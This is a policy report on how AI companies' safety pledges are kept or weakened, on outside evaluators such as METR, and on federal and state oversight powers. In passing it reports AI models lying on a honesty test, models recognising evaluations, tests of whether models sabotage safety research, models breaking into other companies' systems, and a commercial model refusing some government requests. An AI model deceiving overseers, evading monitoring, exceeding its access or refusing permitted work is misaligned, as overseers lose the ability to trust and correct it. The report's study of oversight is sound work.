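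The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached a danger limit, which anyone can check by comparing editions of the policies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the index as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, goes further and accuses the companies of planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The policies are less extreme than he suggests. OpenAI's, for example, lets the company weaken its safeguards to match a rival only under certain conditions.

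### xAI's limit on lying

A company can break a clear promise, word a promise so loosely that nobody can prove a breach, or rewrite a promise before it becomes inconvenient. An enforcer could punish only the first with any confidence, though critics tend to call all three broken promises.

xAI comes closest to a plain breach. Its August 2025 policy barred the release of a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK test. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for a watchdog group called the Midas Project, reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 percent. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control is arguably a greater risk with models that carry out tasks on their own, as coding models do.

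xAI broke its policy unless the policy exempted coding models. The breach was easy to spot because the policy set a numerical limit, but no outside body was responsible for responding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just inside the limit.

### OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with that rating. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

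OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model had both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy, meaning it could work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had no definitive test for this autonomy, so it used substitute tests, and its internal experts agreed that the model had not shown it. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model.

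Several critics found the framework unambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, suggested that OpenAI had failed to follow its plan and was blaming the wording. Encode's president sat on the Future of Life Institute's panel, so Encode's criticism and the panel's are not entirely independent. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped rankings for autonomous work, which made the finding of low autonomy hard to accept.

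OpenAI may have meant the narrower reading all along. But it published that reading together with the model that would otherwise have needed the safeguards, so outsiders could not question it beforehand. It also relied on its own staff to decide whether the model was autonomous enough to require them. Either the promise was too vague to guide the release, or OpenAI broke it.

The dispute matters legally because California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. The state attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny any investigation. Gallagher puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation and notes that investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion.

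### Anthropic's rewritten pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training, announcing the change and giving its reasons. No one has shown that it had broken the promise. Gallagher mostly objects to what Anthropic did shortly before that, when it published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy SB 53 just before the law took effect. Gallagher calls this framework much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with levels of risk but no binding measures attached to them. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, which Anthropic remained free to rewrite.

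Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old promise created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since admitting they had them could force a costly slowdown. He did not believe that Anthropic had actually made unreasonable judgments under that pressure.

This is a respectable argument for changing the policy. A promise that gives a company a reason to fool itself about danger may be worse than a weaker promise it can apply honestly. But the same reasoning also supports keeping the original promise and having someone other than the company decide whether a model is dangerous.

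### Which model was Google running?

Sometimes outsiders cannot establish what happened. Google promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, it released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent.

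When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further safety evaluations before the launch. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along. Only someone with access to Google's records could determine whether it had.

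### Who gets inside the companies

METR has had more of that access than most. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR is funded mainly by donations and has a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. It reports that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it also refuses donations from frontier developers' employees. AI companies do give it large amounts of free tokens, the units they use to measure model use.

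Models can recognise tests, so an evaluator who sees only their final answers could mistake good behaviour during a test for good behaviour in general. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research, another external evaluator, argues that testers looking for deception now need to examine what happens inside the model.

Even governments don't get the same access from every AI company. The publicly funded UK AI Security Institute tested whether three Anthropic models and OpenAI's GPT-5 would sabotage safety research when given simulated jobs at an AI company. The testers could read the full reasoning of the Anthropic models, including an early version of one not yet on sale, but not that of GPT-5. The institute's researchers published their methods and findings (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). As a British agency, the institute has no authority over what a company releases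 in the United States.

Commercial auditors are newer to this work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep access to confidential information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks that should work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor. It finds that even the best current assessments of AI companies lack features that are standard in established industries, including auditors who draw extensively on confidential information.

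Payment is a bigger problem for commercial auditors than for METR or the British institute, because an auditor that depends on a handful of AI companies for its income has a reason to avoid upsetting them. Gallagher also expects that an auditor who checked Anthropic against the company's own compliance framework would find no breach, because Gallagher thinks Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to pass.

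### METR's stay at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that METR had begun work on these terms. Anthropic was also using Accenture, a consulting firm, and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it.

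EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR staff worked in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Between August 12 and October 29, they did the work of about two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR, which took no payment, interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI.

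*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), an article on the French technology site Clubic, reports that Anthropic could not veto the publication of the six independent evaluators' conclusions but could remove any non-public information from what they published. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), METR freely shared its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

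METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This matters for safety because AI that speeds up AI research could leave people less time to notice and fix problems. METR was very unsure of the figure and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. Because so much of the evidence is missing, other researchers cannot easily narrow that range or challenge METR's interpretation of the evidence. METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

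Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since publishing its research methods could speed up the race that worries safety researchers. But it also has a commercial interest in hiding them, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive influenced a particular redaction. A government inspector could at least read the whole file and keep it confidential, but the accord does not provide for one.

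### What happens when an evaluator finds a fault

Earlier in the year, Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It published its original criticism alongside a second review that took account of Anthropic's planned corrections.

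METR's work improved the report. An earlier METR review helped Anthropic notice internal confusion about whether its training methods could make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. In both cases, the company was willing to listen.

In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could publish that opinion but could not order Anthropic to accept it or to add safeguards, whereas the FDA can halt a drug trial.

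### Is METR independent enough?

*Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation will create meaningful oversight. Gyges (2026) had already answered no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, before METR published its November findings. Gyges argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

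METR publicly faulted Anthropic's evidence in May and questioned its position on a threshold in November, which weakens the charge that METR is too friendly with the company to criticise it. The objection that METR lacks authority is much harder to answer. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, but nothing in the arrangement with METR gives it similar protection. There are also few people without ties to the companies who could do the job, because those who understand frontier models best have often worked there or alongside people who do.

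Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, stresses that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reports. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute. An auditor can count the staff with access to model weights, but deciding whether a model is safe still takes a good deal of judgment. Cotra argues that the field cannot develop standards if the evidence behind such judgments stays hidden. Six weeks after Cotra wrote this, Anthropic's redactions hid much of the evidence behind METR's judgments.

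### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. On October 9, 2026, ten days after Altman signed the accord, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (October 2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said its investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

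The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and answered that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

The two accounts are partly compatible. A company that gives evaluators access still has secrets to protect, and an employee whose job includes talking to METR could still share something without permission. But OpenAI wrote the rules on sensitive information, investigated the alleged breach and decided the punishment. Outsiders would need to see what the researchers shared and what their managers had authorised to judge whether dismissal was justified. State whistleblower laws may protect some disclosures, but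 they were not written to settle what an employee may tell a private evaluator during routine work.

METR's assessment of Anthropic relied partly on those fifteen or so interviews with staff. If employees at other companies think talking to an evaluator could get them fired, they will be more guarded, even if OpenAI's account of the October dismissals is correct.

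## What can federal agencies require of a frontier developer?

Unlike METR, federal agencies can compel companies to do a great deal. But Congress granted most of their powers for other purposes, and the only federal scheme designed for frontier models is voluntary.

### The orders of 2023 and 2026

President Biden came closest to a binding federal rule with Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2023). It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Developers of the largest models had to tell the government about their training runs, how they protected model weights and the results of safety tests. The order gave officials no power to stop a release. Trump revoked it in January 2025, which the law firm Linklaters took as a sign that the new administration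 wanted lighter regulation.

By the spring of 2026 the administration was considering oversight again. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that the options included a formal government review of new models. Some officials preferred a system in which the government would see models first but could not block them. The White House invited AI executives to a signing late that month, then abruptly postponed it (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). On June 2, Trump signed a nearly identical text as Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register on June 5 as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gives the government early access to models but no power to block them.

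### How the June 2026 scheme works

The order concerns one danger, a model's ability to hack. It set a deadline of 60 days for building a scheme with these steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency develop classified benchmarks, which are secret tests of how well a model can break into computer systems.
2. They set a threshold of ability above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting White House advisers and other officials.
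3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
4. If the model does qualify, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
5. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days are a maximum, and the period ends when the developer releases the model to the trusted partners, who may have it well before the public does. A developer that gave the government one day would still comply. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) incorrectly describes the period as at least 30 days before public release.

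Trump's order attaches no consequence to a bad result, and under one of its clauses, nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. If the NSA found that a model could break into almost any system, the scheme would help defenders prepare. A new clearinghouse would coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. Agencies would also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use the most capable models for defence.

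If several companies will soon have models with similar hacking skills, giving the people who fix software a few weeks' head start may prevent more damage than delaying one company would. But a head start helps only with dangers that somebody can patch. It does little about a model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon or one that evades its developer's controls, both of which the companies' own policies cover.

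### The framework the White House kept private

On August 3, a White House official announced that the framework for voluntary AI safety tests was finished. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed only days earlier that their models had breached other companies' systems. Those two companies and Google had already commented on a draft of the framework. On August 4, officials went through the text at the White House with all three, Meta, Nvidia and some others. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies present agreed to the arrangement, but the public could not read the text.

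What outsiders know comes mostly from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the August meeting, describes these terms:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk".
- It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and disclaims any restriction on them after release.
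- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have limited access.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single agency in charge.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to release instead of early versions. The government learns more about what customers will get by testing a nearly finished model, but by then the company may have used it internally for months. The limit on employees might partly address this. Nolan thinks it could restrict the developer's own staff, which would be a significant new control on internal use, but the reported wording doesn't make clear whose employees are meant.

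A further Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that by September the companies still did not know how to start the process or who would review their models. One person described the definition of a covered model as, in effect, the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The final text had no process for telling the public about incidents that a model causes before release. Officials had not let attendees scan or photograph the text, so some companies were working from memory. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed on September 10 that the White House had still not released it.

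The administration has given no real explanation for the secrecy. Semafor asked for its reasons and received no reply. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said only that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The benchmarks and the threshold are already classified, and there may be good reasons for that, since a developer that knew the tests might train a model to score just under the threshold, and a foreign government might learn what worries the NSA. But those reasons don't explain why the public cannot know which office reviews a model or how a company applies.

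Smaller developers that were not part of the discussions don't know whether their models qualify, and some complained to Nolan that customers may come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Semafor reported a related worry that firms the White House had not briefed would stay out because they knew too little about the review. Nolan also gives the opposing argument that companies the framework leaves out face fewer obstacles and may catch up faster. Because the framework excludes open models, it does not cover those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, the Chinese developers that worry Washington most.

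People on different sides of the regulation debate objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook only the companies can read "doesn't work". Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, who later welcomed the September accord, argued in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (2026) that hidden criteria harm both trust and innovation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market group, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". That overstates what the order permits, but a company that has to deal with the same officials over exports and contracts may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review.

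### What CAISI can do

CAISI was the main federal tester of frontier models before the June order. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurements and standards and does not regulate companies. Congress set aside up to $10 million to establish the institute in 2024. By comparison, the agreement Anthropic signed with the Pentagon a year later was worth up to $200 million.

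OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements with CAISI in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026, agreeing to evaluations before release (AI Law Wiki, 2026). No law requires developers to sign, and CAISI cannot delay or block the release of a model that performs poorly in testing. CAISI can test open models without permission, and in 2025 it published an unfavorable evaluation of DeepSeek's models.

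Publishing reports on its model reviews was therefore the closest CAISI could come to penalizing a developer. In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause publication while they implemented the new order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites *The Wall Street Journal*. The order doesn't mention CAISI. It gives the Commerce Department a consulting role and leaves the determination to the NSA.

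The NSA has advantages as a judge of hacking because it hacks extensively and can keep the results secret, but that secrecy is also the main objection to choosing it. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill to put a civilian agency in charge, told Nolan that AI governance belongs "where it can be seen and questioned".

### Powers that already bind the companies

The Federal Trade Commission can act when a company deceives its customers. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay, which sold "the world's first robot lawyer", of never testing whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. A frontier developer that advertised safety tests it had not run could face a similar case. The Commission's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over escaped agents may show how far it will take this power. But deception law applies to false statements, and a company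 that openly drops a promise, as Anthropic did in February with its pledge to pause training, has not necessarily made a false statement. The Commission also usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, only for breaching an order the Commission has already obtained against it.

The Commerce Department can act faster through export controls, which let it require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with foreigners in the United States. It uses the same law to limit sales of advanced chips to China. In June the department temporarily suspended access to Anthropic's newest models, a stronger intervention than anything in the order Trump had signed that month. But the law is meant to keep technology from foreign adversaries, so it does not obviously apply to a model that is dangerous to Americans when Americans control it.

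The Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information from companies, as Biden did, and make them accept government orders ahead of other customers' orders. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply its models without safety restrictions.

Procurement gives the government power only over companies that want to sell to it, but nearly all of the leading ones do. An agency can write safety conditions into a contract, test what it buys and buy from another company instead. It can also demand fewer conditions than the company wants, as happened with Anthropic.

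### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how that relationship ended. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive hacking operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. After 18 months of vetting, the department had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance with those limits in place.

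That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits but kept two. Dario Amodei wrote to the Pentagon's Emil Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" term.

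Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on the government or sabotage its systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

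Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including work unrelated to the military. The department then issued formal designations under two laws. The Yale Journal on Regulation observes that one of them was a rarely used security statute, and that the department could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement instead.

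Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic sued twice and got opposite rulings. Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its criticism, and had denied it a fair process. By then the government had backed away from its central claim, that Anthropic kept a back door into its deployed models. Lin blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but accepted that the department may choose its own AI supplier.

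On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. The majority found no retaliation; Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao had questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth's decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

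The government has a serious argument that companies should not set their own limits on lawful military uses of their systems. Congress and the courts determine which uses are lawful, and nobody elected the companies to make policy. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues for the America First Policy Institute that commanders face uncertainty if the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses of it.

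The facts before Lin weaken the practical version of the argument. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the two limits in its terms, so it could not have switched the model off in mid-operation. A model can still refuse a task because of how its developer trained it, and in 2025 an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But that is a reason to test any developer's model before relying on it, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. These facts do not address the argument about democratic authority, though the department could have acted on that argument by buying from another company.

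Officials have disagreed about the ban on Anthropic. A senior Pentagon official reaffirmed it in early September despite comments from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Meanwhile, the government had been discussing using Anthropic's Mythos model for sensitive work.

The surviving designation still shuts Anthropic out of the military contracts it covers. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case* summary listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To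 Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the decision exposes any American company to punishment for refusing a Pentagon demand. The case also changes the incentives for safety promises. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business by keeping these two limits, while no federal agency has penalised a frontier developer for weakening its safety policy.

### The five tests applied

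| Federal power | Same subject as the promises | Binds the company | Outside check | Order to stop or fix | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order and August framework | Hacking ability only | No | Yes, if the company takes part | No | No |
| CAISI agreements | Testing before release | Only those that sign | Yes | No | No |
| Consumer protection law | Only if a promise deceives customers | Yes | Investigators can demand records | Yes | Usually only for breaching an earlier order |
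| Export controls | No, they cover foreign access | Yes | Licence reviews | Yes, for foreign access | Yes |
| Defense Production Act | Reporting, when Biden used it | Yes | Officials can demand information | It can compel supply, but is not a safety recall | Yes |
| Procurement | Whatever the contract covers | Only sellers to the government | The buyer can test | The buyer can refuse the product | Loss of business |

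The scheme closest to the companies' safety promises is voluntary, and the strongest laws cover other subjects. An official could try to combine them, using a classified test to find a danger and export controls to restrict the model. The June suspension suggests this would work, at least for a while. It would also depend on who held office and what they wanted. The same discretion let the Pentagon punish a company for a limit stricter than the law.

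Federal agencies have little power to enforce the most demanding safety commitments, such as OpenAI's promise to halt development at its Critical level. No federal rule requires OpenAI to tell the government that a model has reached that level. If an employee or evaluator revealed it, the Federal Trade Commission could investigate whether OpenAI had misled its customers, but that would take months, and OpenAI could amend its policy and continue training in the meantime.

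## What do California, New York and Illinois require, and can Washington override them?

Three states have gone further than the federal government by making it illegal for a large frontier developer to break its own safety policy. California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on September 29, 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives its starting date as January 1, 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and its final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on July 6, 2026,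 according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

### Who must do what

The three acts share most of their wording. Each defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer, and it is a "large" one if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

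Most of the duties fall on large developers. Smaller ones must still publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the acts set no penalty for smaller developers that break these rules, because the fines apply only to large ones.

The table draws on the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

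| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for a large developer | More than $500 million a year | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | A large developer must write one and follow it | Same | Same |
| Publication | The framework, and a report with each new model | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
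| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
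| Main enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Starting date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 for registration; January 1, 2028 for the framework and audit |

It is hard to say how many companies the computing threshold covers. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), concludes that the California rules would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. It relies on figures from the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed three models above the threshold: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Two companies is almost certainly too few. Outsiders have to estimate the computing power behind most models, and Anthropic, which is missing from the CSIS list, published a framework specifically to comply with SB 53.

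A framework must explain how the company sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside testers, protects unreleased model weights and responds to incidents. It must also cover models that the company uses only internally, including the risk that one evades oversight. These requirements concern "catastrophic risk", which the acts define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

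Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the frameworks that New York and California require identical, but the wording differs in one small way. California and Illinois require a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A New York official could use that wording to reject a framework that states only good intentions.

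New York and Illinois also forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, except that the state does not judge whether the model is safe. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and failing to file it costs $1,000 a day. The registration fee may be more useful, because it makes large developers pay the cost of running the law. New York's new office can also write more rules on reporting and publication without new legislation.

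### How a company's policy becomes a legal duty

When an xAI model exceeded the company's own limit on lying in August 2025, no public body was responsible for responding. If a large developer now put such a limit in its SB 53 framework and then released a model that exceeded it, California's attorney general could sue the company.

That is a real change, but the company still chooses the limit. The acts require it to describe its thresholds but don't set a minimum for them. They don't require it to withhold a dangerous model unless its own framework does. It can also rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The acts don't let the state reject or delay the change. OpenAI could therefore put its promise to halt development at the Critical level into its framework, later drop the promise, and take up to 30 days to disclose and explain the change.

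Companies can also keep their stricter promises in a separate voluntary document, as Gallagher accuses Anthropic of doing. Another clause partly closes this gap by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, wherever they appear. A company that falsely claimed to have installed a voluntary safeguard could break the law even if its official framework didn't mention the safeguard. But the clause exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, which would protect many optimistic forecasts.

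CSIS finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice" became law. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer bills in California, New York or Illinois has such a rule. Lawmakers also removed mandatory outside evaluations from SB 53 and the RAISE Act before finalizing them, amid industry opposition. The remaining requirements mostly match what careful companies already said they did. The laws matter more for a company that would rather publish nothing, or that might otherwise stop publishing when its competitors did.

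The states added some duties that the companies had not taken on in their joint promises. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, by default every three months. California lets the developer set a different reasonable schedule, while New York's office must agree to it. The summaries give officials some information about models that no customer has seen, though much less than access to the models would.

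California and Illinois also protect employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. In California, if an employee shows that a report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. These protections do not cover reports to private evaluators such as METR, although another law might.

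### What the Illinois audit adds

Only Illinois requires an outside audit, and its rules cover several points that the September accord left open. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer cannot make the auditor's pay depend on the result. The auditor must employ or contract with people who have technical expertise in frontier-model safety. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, but it can require the auditor to read them on the premises and forbid copying.

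The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material departures and assess its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, which the accord does not require. A developer that skips the Illinois audit can also be fined.

The rule on financial interests would not stop a small audit firm from relying on fees from two or three developers. The auditor's main task is to check compliance, which does not establish whether the framework would prevent a catastrophe. The state also sees less than the auditor, because the act lets the company redact trade secrets and other sensitive material even from the copy it gives the attorney general, much as Anthropic redacted METR's October assessment.

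### When a model breaks into another company

A large developer might discover that one of its models has broken into a software firm's servers and read customer files. If nobody was hurt, the damage was modest and the model did nothing to hide what it was doing, the developer would probably not have to report the incident under any of the three laws.

They use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four events:

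- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

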